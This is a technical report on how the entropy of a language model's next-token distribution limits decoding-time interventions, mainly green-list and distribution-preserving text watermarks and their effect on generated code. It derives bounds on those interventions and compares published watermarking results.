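# Output entropy as the limit on watermarking, constrained decoding, guidance and logit steering

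## What a decoder can change and how entropy measures it

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, usually 50,000 or more. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text so far as input and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The decoder, a separate and much simpler procedure, picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text.

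Because the decoder is separate from the model, whoever runs a model can change its output without retraining it. A decoding-time intervention changes how the decoder chooses tokens without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers use such interventions to hide a statistical watermark in text, force output into a format such as JSON, strengthen the effect of a prompt, or push the text towards some style or topic. *AutoCRAT* (2026), a paper on controlling how models reason, treats many of them as transformations of the next-token distribution. If the model is frozen and the decoder can't go back and revise earlier text, it can only transform this distribution or decide when to stop. It can make the distribution more or less random, remove its least likely tokens, raise some scores, or mask some tokens out. *AutoCRAT* excludes outside help such as a second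 model, but interventions that use one still have to act through the same distribution.

Watermarks, format constraints and steering may share a common limit. If a model has put 99.9% of its probability on one token, a decoder has only 0.1% left to rearrange, whatever its purpose. This report examines whether that uncommitted probability is a single limited resource that all three methods draw on. The answer depends on what "limited" means, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

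### From logits to a chosen token

The last layer of a model produces a logit for every token, a raw score that can be any number. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, give the standard account of what follows. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(x) = e^z(x) / Σ e^z(y), with the sum running over every token y in the vocabulary.

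Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as likely. Because the exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability, even one that would be absurd as the next word.

The decoder then either samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, or decodes greedily, always taking the most likely token. Samplers often first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it.

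### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. The surprise of a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half carries one bit of surprise and a certain token carries none. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Take two tokens with probability 0.5 each and the entropy is 1 bit. Change the split to 0.99 and 0.01 and it drops to 0.08 bits. The rare token is very surprising (6.6 bits) but turns up so seldom that it adds little to the average. Steps of this second kind, where nearly all the probability lies on one token, are low-entropy steps. The example of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the word "Barack", which "Obama" follows almost without exception in many collections of text. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, read the exponential of the entropy as an effective number of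 candidates, which gives 2 for the even split and 1.06 for the uneven one. (Averaged over a text, the same idea gives the branching factor, which matters later for post-training.)

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a changed distribution q has moved from the original p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x)/p(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Making an even choice nearly certain, by moving from 50/50 to 99/1, gives a divergence of 0.92 bits, while the reverse move gives 2.33 bits. Some of the formulas below are in nats (natural-logarithm units), and one nat is 1.44 bits.

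KL divergence measures only how far a decoder moves from the model's own distribution, not whether the change is an improvement. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, conclude that steering necessarily degrades a model's predictions. Their proof assumes a model that already matches its data perfectly, so any change must make its predictions worse, but their measurements on real models, over a million tokens of web text, show the same pattern. Changing the distribution can still improve performance on other tasks. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, raised frozen models' scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks by learning a single fixed list of logit adjustments and adding it at every step.

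### The tilt

Suppose a score s(x) measures some quality that the operator wants more of. It might be 1 for tokens on a favoured list and 0 for the rest. The obvious move is to add β·s(x) to each token's logit, where β sets the strength of the push. Softmax exponentiates logits, so this amounts to multiplying each probability by e^(β·s(x)) and rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

q(x) = p(x) e^(β·s(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of the numerators.

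This operation is the tilt, and it is the cheapest one available: no other distribution reaches the same average score with a smaller KL divergence from the original. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves this for diffusion models, a different family of generators, but the argument carries over word for word. Let Q be any rival distribution whose average score is at least as high as the tilt's. In nats,

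KL(Q‖p) − KL(q‖p) = KL(Q‖q) + β (average of s under Q − average of s under q).

Neither term on the right can be negative when β is positive, so Q is at least as far from p as the tilt is. The tilt is also the distribution that maximizes the expected score minus a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from p. *Length Value Model* (2026) derives it this way for a single decoding step, using a prediction of remaining length as the score, to make answers shorter.

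No intervention can raise the average score more than a tilt with the same KL divergence. Calculating the increase from a tilt therefore gives an upper limit for every other intervention.

For a favoured list the formula becomes very simple. If the listed tokens have total probability m and each gets a bias of d, their total rises to

m·e^d / (1 − m + m·e^d).

The bias multiplies the odds of sampling a token from the list by e^d. A bias of 2 multiplies them by 7.4 in every row below.

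| Probability of the list before | After a bias of 2 | Gain | Variance of the score before | KL cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.0099 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

The same push moves 38 percentage points of probability in the first row and about half a point in the last. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) derives upper bounds on this movement for small numerical differences between programs that run the same model, but the bounds hold for any change to the logits. If the largest and smallest changes to any token's logit differ by d, then at temperature 1 at most tanh(d/4) of the probability can move. For d = 2 that is 0.46, and a list whose total probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 reaches this limit.

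### Response to a small push

The column of variances explains the column of gains. When β increases very slightly, each token's probability changes at the rate q(x)·(s(x) − s̄), where s̄ is the current average score, so tokens that score above average gain probability and those below average lose it. The rate at which the average score changes is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by s(x). That sum equals the average of s² minus the square of the average of s, which is the variance of the score.

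A small push changes the average score at a rate equal to the score's variance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this in a simplified model of steering, and *RIVO* (2026), a paper on research agents, derives it for a change to the logits at one token. Since a variance cannot be negative, pushing harder never lowers the average. For a favoured list with total probability m, the variance is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when m is 0.5 and close to zero when m is near 0 or 1.

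Entropy enters through a short chain of inequalities. Let the score lie between 0 and 1 and let p₁ be the probability of the most likely token. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the average squared distance from any other point is at least as large. Measure from the top token's own score, then. The top token contributes nothing, and every other token contributes at most its own probability, so the variance is at most 1 − p₁. The second link is an old result of Hellman and Raviv about the error rate of a best guess, which Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, restate: 1 − p₁ is at most half the entropy in bits. Together,

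rate of response = variance of the score ≤ 1 − p₁ ≤ H/2.

For the 99/1 split and a score that separates the two tokens, the three numbers are 0.0099, 0.01 and 0.04. Low entropy therefore guarantees that a small push has only a weak effect.

This guarantee is useful only below half a bit of entropy, where the right-hand side reaches 0.25, the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. Santhi and Vardy describe the half-entropy bound as extremely loose at high entropy and propose 1 − 2^(−H) instead, which never exceeds 1. Their bound does not help here, because it passes 0.25 even sooner, at 0.42 bits.

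Entropy is also a slightly indirect measure of how much probability lies outside the top token. *ACPO* (2026) derives the highest entropy possible for a given top probability, which occurs when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open model in Wu and Xu's experiments, has 152,064 token indices. If its top token has probability 0.99 and the other 1% is spread evenly over the rest, the entropy is 0.25 bits, three times the two-token figure. The first inequality still caps the response at 0.01, because the probability outside the top token is the same in both cases.

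High entropy does not guarantee that a small push will have an effect. Suppose the next token is one of eight colour names, each with probability 1/8, so the entropy is 3 bits. If the score rewards digits, all eight names score zero, the variance is zero and a small push does nothing. If the score rewards four of the eight names, the variance is 0.25 and the push has its largest possible effect. The entropy is the same in both cases, but the likely tokens differ in score only in the second.

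Variance sets the price as well. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that the KL cost of a small change to the logits is, to leading order, half the variance of that change under the original distribution. Write V for the variance of the score. A small push β then gains βV and costs β²V/2 nats, so eliminating β gives the price of a gain g:

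cost ≈ g² / (2V).

The same small gain requires 25 times as much KL divergence from the model's original distribution at a step where the variance is 0.01 as at one where it is 0.25. If the bias is fixed instead of the gain, both the gain and the divergence shrink as the variance falls, so a modest bias at a near-certain step has almost no effect, useful or harmful.

### Why the limit is soft

The half-variance rule is an approximation for small pushes. It estimates a KL divergence of 0.72 bits for the first row of the table, where the true value is 0.47, and 0.003 bits for the last row, where the true value is 0.012. As Entesari and colleagues warn, the rule can overestimate or underestimate because pushing changes the variance. Cohen and colleagues give the exact divergence as an integral that uses the variance V(t) at each push strength t, KL = ∫ t·V(t) dt from 0 to β. When a favoured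 token starts at a probability of 0.001 and becomes more likely, the variance rises, so each further unit of push has a larger effect than the last.

Softmax leaves every token with some probability, so a large enough bias can force any of them. Lifting a token from 0.001 to 0.5 means raising its odds from 1 in 999 to even, which takes a bias of ln 999, about 6.9. The KL cost is 3.98 bits. Apply the identical bias to a token that starts at 0.5 and it ends at 0.999. The amount of probability moved is the same, 0.499, but the cost is only 0.99 bits. In the extreme, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues show, an unlimited push puts everything on the highest-scoring tokens regardless of what the model preferred. (A mask that forbids tokens outright has the same effect as an unlimited bias, and its cost depends on the feasible mass, the total probability of the tokens it still allows.)

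A decoder can therefore still change a nearly certain output, but doing so requires more KL divergence, and the amount required grows slowly as the starting probability of the new token falls. One bit is enough to raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 1. It can also raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.17, or one in a million to about 0.07, so a thousandfold drop in the starting probability cuts the achievable probability by a little more than half.

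The word "budget" is also misleading because a decoder can increase entropy. Sampling the 99/1 split at a temperature of 2 turns it into roughly 91/9, which raises the entropy from 0.08 to 0.44 bits. Entropy therefore depends on the sampling method as well as the model, although raising it this way is itself a departure from the model, with a KL divergence of 0.18 bits.

Greedy decoding behaves differently, because a logit change either switches the chosen token or has no effect. Wu and Xu prove that the top token cannot change as long as its lead over the runner-up, measured in logits, exceeds the range of the logit change. Evans and colleagues show that this lead has to grow as entropy falls. When two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the lead is 4.6, so a bias of 2 has no effect. At an exact tie, any bias toward one token determines the choice. Wu and Xu measured the lead at the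 first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The median was 2.31, which makes the top token about ten times as likely as the next. A tenth of the questions had leads below 0.35 and a tenth had leads above 7.16. A bias of 2 would therefore not change the greedy choice on more than half the questions, and even a bias of 6.9 would not change it on about one in ten. These measurements cover only first tokens, and leads in the middle of a sentence may be quite different.

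### One step and the whole sequence

Entropy at a single step differs from entropy over a whole text, and the two are easy to confuse in arguments about interventions. By the chain rule, the entropy of a complete text is the sum of the average next-token entropy at each position, where the average is over the possible preceding texts.

Suppose a prompt asks for the result of a coin toss, followed by a stock twenty-token sentence that depends on the result. The text has one bit of entropy, all in the first token. Biasing that token toward heads is enough to get heads and the sentence that goes with it. A watermark has to accumulate evidence over many tokens, but this text has at most one bit of entropy for it to use.

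Even the total entropy is a poor guide to how the text will respond. Two hundred steps that each split 99% to 1% between two tokens add up to about 16 bits, and so do sixteen even two-way choices among 184 certain tokens. If one token at each uncertain step scores 1 and the other scores 0, the summed variance of the score is about 2 in the first text and 4 in the second. The second text therefore responds about twice as strongly to a small push toward the higher-scoring tokens.

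KL divergence adds up over positions in the same way, but in the formulas of both Cohen and colleagues and Entesari and colleagues, the average runs over the prefixes that the *changed* model produces. An intervention at one step changes which later steps arise. Forcing an unlikely word, for example, can make the model's later predictions much less or more certain, so the original text's entropies don't fix how much entropy is available to later interventions. Entesari and colleagues find that this effect is second-order, and negligible when the interventions are small.

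When a score applies only to a finished text, such as whether an answer is correct, the best decoder is still a tilt, but over whole texts. Cohen and colleagues show how to apply this tilt token by token, by adding to each token's logit the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over everything the model might write after that token. This requires looking ahead, and a fixed bias reproduces it only if the ideal correction follows the same pattern in every context.

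The improvement that Cohen and colleagues can guarantee for the ideal tilt also grows with a variance, that of the reward across the model's own attempts. This variance is 0.25 on a problem the model solves half the time, and about 0.001 on one it solves, or fails, once in a thousand tries. The text can have high entropy while the reward has no variance, as when a model words its solution in countless ways but always reaches the same answer.

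This report tests the claim that, at a fixed KL divergence from the unmodified model, the entropy of that model's output determines the most that any decoding-time intervention can achieve, whatever its purpose. For a single step and a score between 0 and 1, the arithmetic shows that this maximum does fall to zero as the entropy does, though slowly. Real text mostly has higher entropy, and there the limit could just as well depend on the probability of a particular set of tokens or the variance of a particular score.

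## The green-list watermark, which adds a bias to part of the vocabulary

In the previous section, the operator favoured tokens that it wanted in the text. A watermark can favour any tokens, as long as someone who knows which ones were favoured can later show that the text contains more of them than expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore draw a new random list of tokens at every step and raise the probabilities of the tokens on it. Their scheme works well on news articles but badly on computer code, and most later repairs try to improve its performance on code.

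### Marking and detecting a text

At each step, the decoder does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the previous token (a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token) and uses it to seed a random number generator.
2. With that generator it splits the vocabulary into a green list, which gets a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which gets the rest.
3. It adds a bias δ to the logit of every green token.
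4. It applies softmax and samples the next token as usual.

An operator who wants to keep the lists private mixes a secret key into the hash.

Detection doesn't require the model. Anyone with the hashing rule can rebuild the green list at each position from the token before it, and check whether the next token is on it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists picks green tokens a fraction γ of the time, so T tokens should contain about γT green ones, with a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count G lies above that:

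z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the bias is 2. Of the 36 tokens the model wrote, 28 were green, compared with 9 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 2.6, so z is 19/2.6, or about 7.3. They put the probability of such a count in human text at 6 in 100 trillion, using a normal approximation that is poor this far from the mean. The exact binomial probability is nearer 5 in 100 billion, which is still small enough to conclude that the text is watermarked.

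The usual threshold is z = 4, which human text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. This rate is calculated as if colours at different positions were independent, but a repeated pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. They tested the scheme on about 500 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, from the small open model OPT-1.3B. With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, the texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. With a bias of 1, it caught 76.7%.

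### How much evidence a token can carry

How far the count rises above chance depends on how spread out the next-token distributions are. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the spread with what they call spike entropy:

S(p, c) = Σ p(x) / (1 + c·p(x)), where c = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

They prove that if the average spike entropy of a text is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

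T · S* · γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, c is 0.76 and the last factor is 0.88. Spike entropy then ranges from 0.57, when one token is certain, to almost 1, when all tokens are equally likely. The guaranteed share of green tokens at the minimum is one half, the same as chance. The news texts had an average spike entropy of 0.807, which guarantees 142 green tokens out of 200.

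The variance rule from the previous section shows why this measure suits the watermark better than ordinary entropy does. With a score of 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, the average variance over random lists is

γ(1 − γ)(1 − Σ p(x)²).

The sum Σ p(x)² is the probability that two independent samples from the distribution give the same token. At each step, a weak green-list watermark therefore increases the expected number of green tokens in proportion to the probability that two such samples differ. For a small bias, the bound of Kirchenbauer and colleagues reduces to the same expression.

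Ordinary entropy can mislead about how much the watermark gains. As the previous section showed, spreading the last 1% of a 99/1 split over a large vocabulary triples the entropy. But two samples still disagree just under 2% of the time, and the watermark gains almost the same amount as before.

The next table gives the resulting length of text a detector needs, again with half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2.

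| Next-token distribution at every step | Expected share of green tokens | Tokens needed for an average z-score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Many equally likely tokens | 0.88 | 28 |
| Two tokens at 50% each | 0.69 | 110 |
| Two tokens at 99% and 1% | 0.517 | about 13,800 |

The number in the last row is large because the z-score grows only with the square root of the text's length, so halving the excess of green tokens quadruples the text required. A watermark can still be detected in text where the model is nearly certain of each token, but this takes 13,800 tokens, far more than most answers contain.

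The detector's misses on news text fit this account. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector found the watermark in all 375 of the rest. In one of the missed texts, the model had reproduced a sports report almost word for word. The output's spike entropy was 0.58, barely above the minimum, and its z-score was −1.13.

### Hard and soft lists on a line of code

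Kirchenbauer and colleagues name two difficulties with low-entropy text. A person and a model will often write the same thing, so no test could tell their texts apart. And if a watermark does force a different token, the new token is one that the model considered unlikely, which tends to damage the text. Their example is a line of code that adds up an array:

`for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`

After the first few symbols, hardly anything else can follow.

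The first version of the scheme, the hard list, bans red tokens outright. Suppose a line of code needs 15 more specific tokens and half the vocabulary is green. The probability that all 15 are green is 1 in 32,768, and otherwise the decoder has to write something else. The watermark is very easy to detect because every token is green, but the code is almost certainly wrong.

The soft list, with its finite bias, usually leaves the line correct. Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 99% and a single wrong one 1%. Without a watermark, all 15 tokens are correct 86% of the time. A bias of 2 raises the wrong token's probability from 1% to 7% when it is green and the correct token is red. Averaged over all colour assignments, the error rate is 2.3% per step, and the whole line is correct 71% of the time. The expected number of green tokens rises only from 7.5 to just under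 7.8, which is too little to be useful as evidence. With greedy decoding, the line is always correct because a bias of 2 cannot overcome a logit lead of 4.6, but the watermark then leaves no trace in it.

Raising the bias makes both numbers larger. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of the damage. The model had written "return", and its most likely next token was "sum", which was correct. The random split put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, and the decoder wrote "mean", which broke the program. Code also tends to be short, which leaves a detector with little evidence. The human-written solutions in the paper's three sets of programming problems average 57 tokens.

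### Skipping and discounting near-certain steps

Lee and colleagues propose a fix called SWEET, which is an entropy gate. The decoder computes the entropy of each next-token distribution and adds the bias only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector recomputes the entropies and counts green tokens only at the positions above the threshold.

A toy calculation shows why it helps to ignore near-certain tokens. In a text of 200 tokens, where 40 are even two-way choices and 160 are 99/1 splits, the expected z-score is 1.5 if the detector counts every token. The 160 near-certain tokens contribute about a quarter of the excess green tokens but four fifths of the variance. If the detector counts only the 40 open choices, z rises to 2.4 because the gate removes noise from the test, although the text contains no more evidence. Applying the gate during generation also removes 160 chances for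 the bias to cause an error.

Lee and colleagues tested this with StarCoder, an open code model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with automatic tests. They measured quality by pass@1, the percentage of generated programs that pass all the tests, and detection by AUROC, the probability that a marked program scores higher than a human-written one (0.5 is guessing). Without a watermark, pass@1 was 33.4%. Among settings with an AUROC of at least 0.9, the best pass@1 was 25.3% for the plain green list and 32.6% for SWEET. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, pass@1 fell from 26.3% to 8.6% with the plain list and to 18.8% with SWEET, so the gate reduces the loss of correctness but does not always remove it. As the threshold rises, correctness approaches that of the unmarked model, while detection first improves and then declines because too few marked tokens remain.

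An entropy gate counts every token above its threshold equally, although a choice among eight likely tokens gives more evidence of a watermark than a choice between two. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each token a weight. Its method, EWD, leaves text generation unchanged and changes only how the detector counts green tokens. In the simplest version, a token's weight is its spike entropy minus the lowest value that spike entropy can take.

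The expected z-score is highest when each token's weight is proportional to its expected excess of green over chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' lower bound, minus the chance rate γ, is exactly proportional to spike entropy minus its minimum, so EWD comes close to the best possible reweighting of the same text. In the toy example above, ideal weights raise z only from 2.41 to 2.45, because that text has just two kinds of token. Real code has many kinds, so the difference can be larger there.

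Lu and colleagues isolated the effect by running three detectors on the same watermarked programs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the plain count detected 33.1% of the HumanEval programs, SWEET's detector 45.5% and EWD 46.6%. On MBPP, a larger set of entry-level Python problems, the figures were 11.5%, 40.9% and 56.7%. All three detected nearly all of the watermarked news text.

Unlike the original scheme, both methods need the model at detection time to recompute the entropies, and ideally also the prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the real MBPP prompts with a generic one, EWD's F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) fell from 0.83 to 0.60 at a false-positive rate of 5%. The plain count, which doesn't use the prompt, stayed at 0.50.

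*Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the large model by training a small classifier to predict from the preceding text whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold. After "import numpy as", for instance, it should predict low entropy, because "np" is nearly certain. The classifier and the embedding model that feeds it have 0.13 billion parameters, against 15.5 billion for StarCoder. On HumanEval, the method reached a pass@1 of 29.4% with an AUROC of 0.941, while SWEET with the full model averaged 30.1% and 0.944.

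*Invisible Entropy* also searches for a separate threshold for each text, based partly on how the number of green tokens changes. The paper argues that this leaves the false-positive rate unchanged, but its proof assumes the threshold is fixed in advance. Choosing the threshold after seeing the green count is a form of multiple testing, so the textbook error rates may not hold. The measured comparisons don't depend on that proof.

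SWEET avoids damaging the output at steps that carry almost no evidence, EWD keeps those steps from diluting the count, and the small classifier makes the same selection with less computation. None of these three methods raises the limit that entropy places on the watermark.

### Balancing the two lists

A random split can also leave available entropy unused. Suppose two tokens have 50% probability each. Half the time, both land on the same list, so the bias raises both or neither and has no effect. *SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) prevents this by sorting the tokens by logit and pairing neighbours, first with second, third with fourth, and so on. A keyed coin flip then assigns one member of each pair to the green list and the other to the red list.

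If p₁ is the probability of the most likely token, a balanced split keeps the green list's total probability between (1 − p₁)/2 and (1 + p₁)/2. The variance of the green score is therefore at least (1 − p₁²)/4, whereas a random split can reduce it to almost zero. When the choice is between two equally likely tokens, balancing doubles the average variance from 0.125 to 0.25, the maximum. With a bias of 2, balancing reduces the text needed for a z-score of 4 from 110 tokens to 28.

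Balancing gives the watermark more room without changing the model's entropy, because the score now separates the likely tokens. Part of the improvement arises because the same bias moves the distribution further when the variance is larger. But balancing also helps when the KL divergence is held fixed. By the half-variance rule, when the variance doubles, dividing a small bias by √2 keeps the KL divergence the same and still makes the z-score √2 times as high.

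Balancing helps too little to be useful when the model is nearly certain of the next token. For a 99/1 split, it again doubles the variance, but only from 0.005 to 0.01, and a detector would still need about 3,450 tokens. Gu, Du and Grundy acknowledge that no scheme can do much when the model is overwhelmingly confident in one token without making the text worse.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, with half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2. "Detected" in the table is the percentage of programs the detector flags at a false-positive rate of 1%.

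| Watermark | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval detected | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 0.6 | 42.3 | 1.9 |
| Plain green list | 26.2 | 22.0 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Plain, balanced lists | 25.6 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 58.7 |
| SWEET | 26.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 | 53.7 |
| SWEET, balanced lists | 29.9 | 50.0 | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| EWD | 26.5 | 32.9 | 37.6 | 57.4 |
| EWD, balanced lists | 27.8 | 50.6 | 38.1 | 74.3 |

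Balancing improves detection in every pair of rows, often by a lot. Its effect on correctness is less clear. EWD doesn't alter generation, so its pass@1 should equal that of the plain list. On this model it nearly does, but on LLaMA-3-8B the two HumanEval figures were 34.1% and 27.4%. Differences of a few points in these experiments may well be noise, and it is plausible but not established that balancing doesn't reduce correctness. Balancing also depends on logits that the detector must reproduce. With a generic prompt in place of the original, balancing improved detection in some cases and worsened it in others. For example, EWD's detection rate on HumanEval fell from 43.3% to 28.0% when Gu, Du and Grundy added balanced lists.

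*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) also splits the tokens by rank, with even ranks on one list and odd ranks on the other. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, it reports a pass@1 of 36.8% and an AUROC of 0.83, against 29.9% and 0.72 for the plain green list. Not all of that is due to the bias, because the rule usually makes the list containing the most likely token green when entropy is low. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and one bit of entropy, it does so roughly 97% of the time. The decoder is greedy, so unmarked output from the same model would also contain many green tokens, but the paper compares only with human text.

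### What marking code costs now

In results from 2026, a green list consistently lowers correctness, but the size of the loss varies widely. Gu, Du and Grundy found a loss of four to six points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, after fine-tuning it on code, with a higher bias of 3 and a green list of only a quarter of the vocabulary. On HumanEval, pass@1 fell from 55.2% to 30.8% with the plain list and to 42.0% with SWEET, with detection AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.80 respectively. SWEET's loss was much larger than Lee and colleagues had reported three years earlier, and its detection was weaker. *RMCW* (2026), whose watermark uses error-correcting codes, found that every scheme it tested lowered pass@1 on MBPP, to 35.7% with the plain green list and 34.5% with its own scheme.

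The price rises again when the watermark has to carry a message, such as a user's identity, and not merely a yes or no. Xu, Liu and Yin (2026), in *SynMark*, embedded eight bits in each HumanEval solution. CodeLlama-7B solved 22.0% of the problems unmarked, and between 2.4% and 8.5% with four earlier schemes. Their own kept 19.7%, and recovered 88.5% of the bits. (If errors in different bits were independent, the whole message would come out right a little over a third of the time.)

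SynMark reduces the bias when the most likely token is a keyword, an operator or white space and the full bias would let a favoured token narrowly overtake it. The reduction is large enough that the original token stays the most likely. If a favoured token was already close behind, SynMark applies the full bias. Together with a new way of assigning message bits to positions, this rule raised pass@1 on another model, OpenCoder-1.5B, from 25.6% to 37.0%, close to the 40.2% it scored without a watermark. Xu and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the smaller bias.

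SynMark's rule depends on a token's role in the program as well as on entropy. An entropy gate can't distinguish between roles. When a model gives "sum" and "mean" similar probabilities, the entropy is high, but one of them may be a bug, whereas a choice between two variable names is usually harmless. In *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) measured higher average entropy at names and literal values than at keywords, operators and punctuation. They put a stronger bias on the names and values, and never boost a token that the language's grammar forbids at that point. In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) leave syntax tokens unmarked and report that this preserves correctness in Python, C++ and Java. Code therefore has less room for a watermark than its entropy suggests, because some of the model's uncertainty is about which program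 is correct.

Retraining can avoid this limit. Javidnia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write code that passes its tests and that a separate classifier can recognise. Pass@1 on HumanEval rose to 58.2%, above the unmarked model's score, presumably because the training also rewarded working programs. The AUROC on HumanEval was 0.73, below both green-list methods, but on MBPP it was 0.91, slightly above them.

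## SynthID-Text and other watermarks that leave the output distribution unchanged

A green list can break code because it raises the probability of some wrong tokens. Another family of watermarks avoids this by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. An ordinary sampler uses a fresh random number to choose each token, but these watermarks compute that number from a secret key. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers and test whether they were used to choose the tokens.

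A watermark is distribution-preserving (many papers say "distortion-free") if, averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. A single fixed key still skews or even fully determines the choice of tokens. The best-known watermark of this kind is SynthID-Text, which Google applies to the answers of its Gemini chatbot.

### Why entropy is a strict limit here

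Suppose a key k turns the model's next-token distribution p into q_k. The evidence that a token carries about the key is their mutual information I, which equals the average KL divergence of q_k from p:

I = average over keys of KL(q_k‖p) = H(p) − average over keys of H(q_k).

The second equality holds because the distributions q_k average to p. Entropy is never negative, so the information cannot exceed H(p), the entropy of the token. Each bit of evidence is a bit of the model's uncertainty that the key removes, so the evidence reaches this limit when the key fully determines the token. By the chain rule, the information from a whole text cannot exceed the text's total entropy.

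This limit doesn't apply to a green list, because its distributions don't average to p. A large enough bias can force a one-in-a-million token at a step with almost no entropy, which gives a KL divergence of about 20 bits.

The limit on information also limits the error rates. Suppose a detector should catch 95% of marked texts while flagging only 1% of the unmarked texts that the same model writes. A standard inequality between KL divergence and error rates shows that this takes at least 6 bits of entropy. The coin-toss text of the first section, with its single bit, can never carry such a watermark. A text of 99/1 steps has 0.08 bits per token and needs at least 75 tokens. (Human text also differs from a model's in style, and a detector could exploit that, but the evidence would then not come from the watermark.)

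### Sampling with a key

Christ, Gunn and Zamir describe a simple keyed sampler for a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). The key supplies a number u for each position, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The decoder writes A if u is at most p(A), and B otherwise. If A and B are equally likely, u = 0.3 gives A and u = 0.8 gives B. If A has probability 0.99, both values of u give A, and only a u above 0.99 gives B.

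The detector needs the key but not the model. It scores each A with ln(1/u) and each B with ln(1/(1 − u)). In text written without the key, this score averages 1 per token, regardless of content. In marked text, A tends to occur when u is small and B when u is large, and Christ and colleagues show that this raises the average to 1 + H ln 2, with H in bits.

| Next-token distribution at every step | Entropy (bits) | Average score in marked text | Tokens for an average z-score of 4 | Tokens if the detector also has the exact probabilities |
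|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1.693 | 33 | 15 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 | 1.056 | 5,100 | 520 |

Entropy falls by a factor of 12 between the two rows, and the text required grows by a factor of about 150, following the same square-root rule as for green lists. Keyed sampling still needs only about a third as much text as the plain green list with a bias of 2. Balanced green lists need somewhat less than keyed sampling, but they change the model's probabilities.

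The last column describes a detector that can rerun the model on the original prompt and check whether each token is the one the key selects. Marked text always passes. Unmarked text from the same model passes a 99/1 step 98% of the time, since that is how often two independent samples agree. Its chance of passing 520 such steps is 3 in 100,000, which matches the false-alarm rate of a z-score of 4. A detector rarely has the prompt, and most of the gap between 520 and 5,100 tokens comes from working without it.

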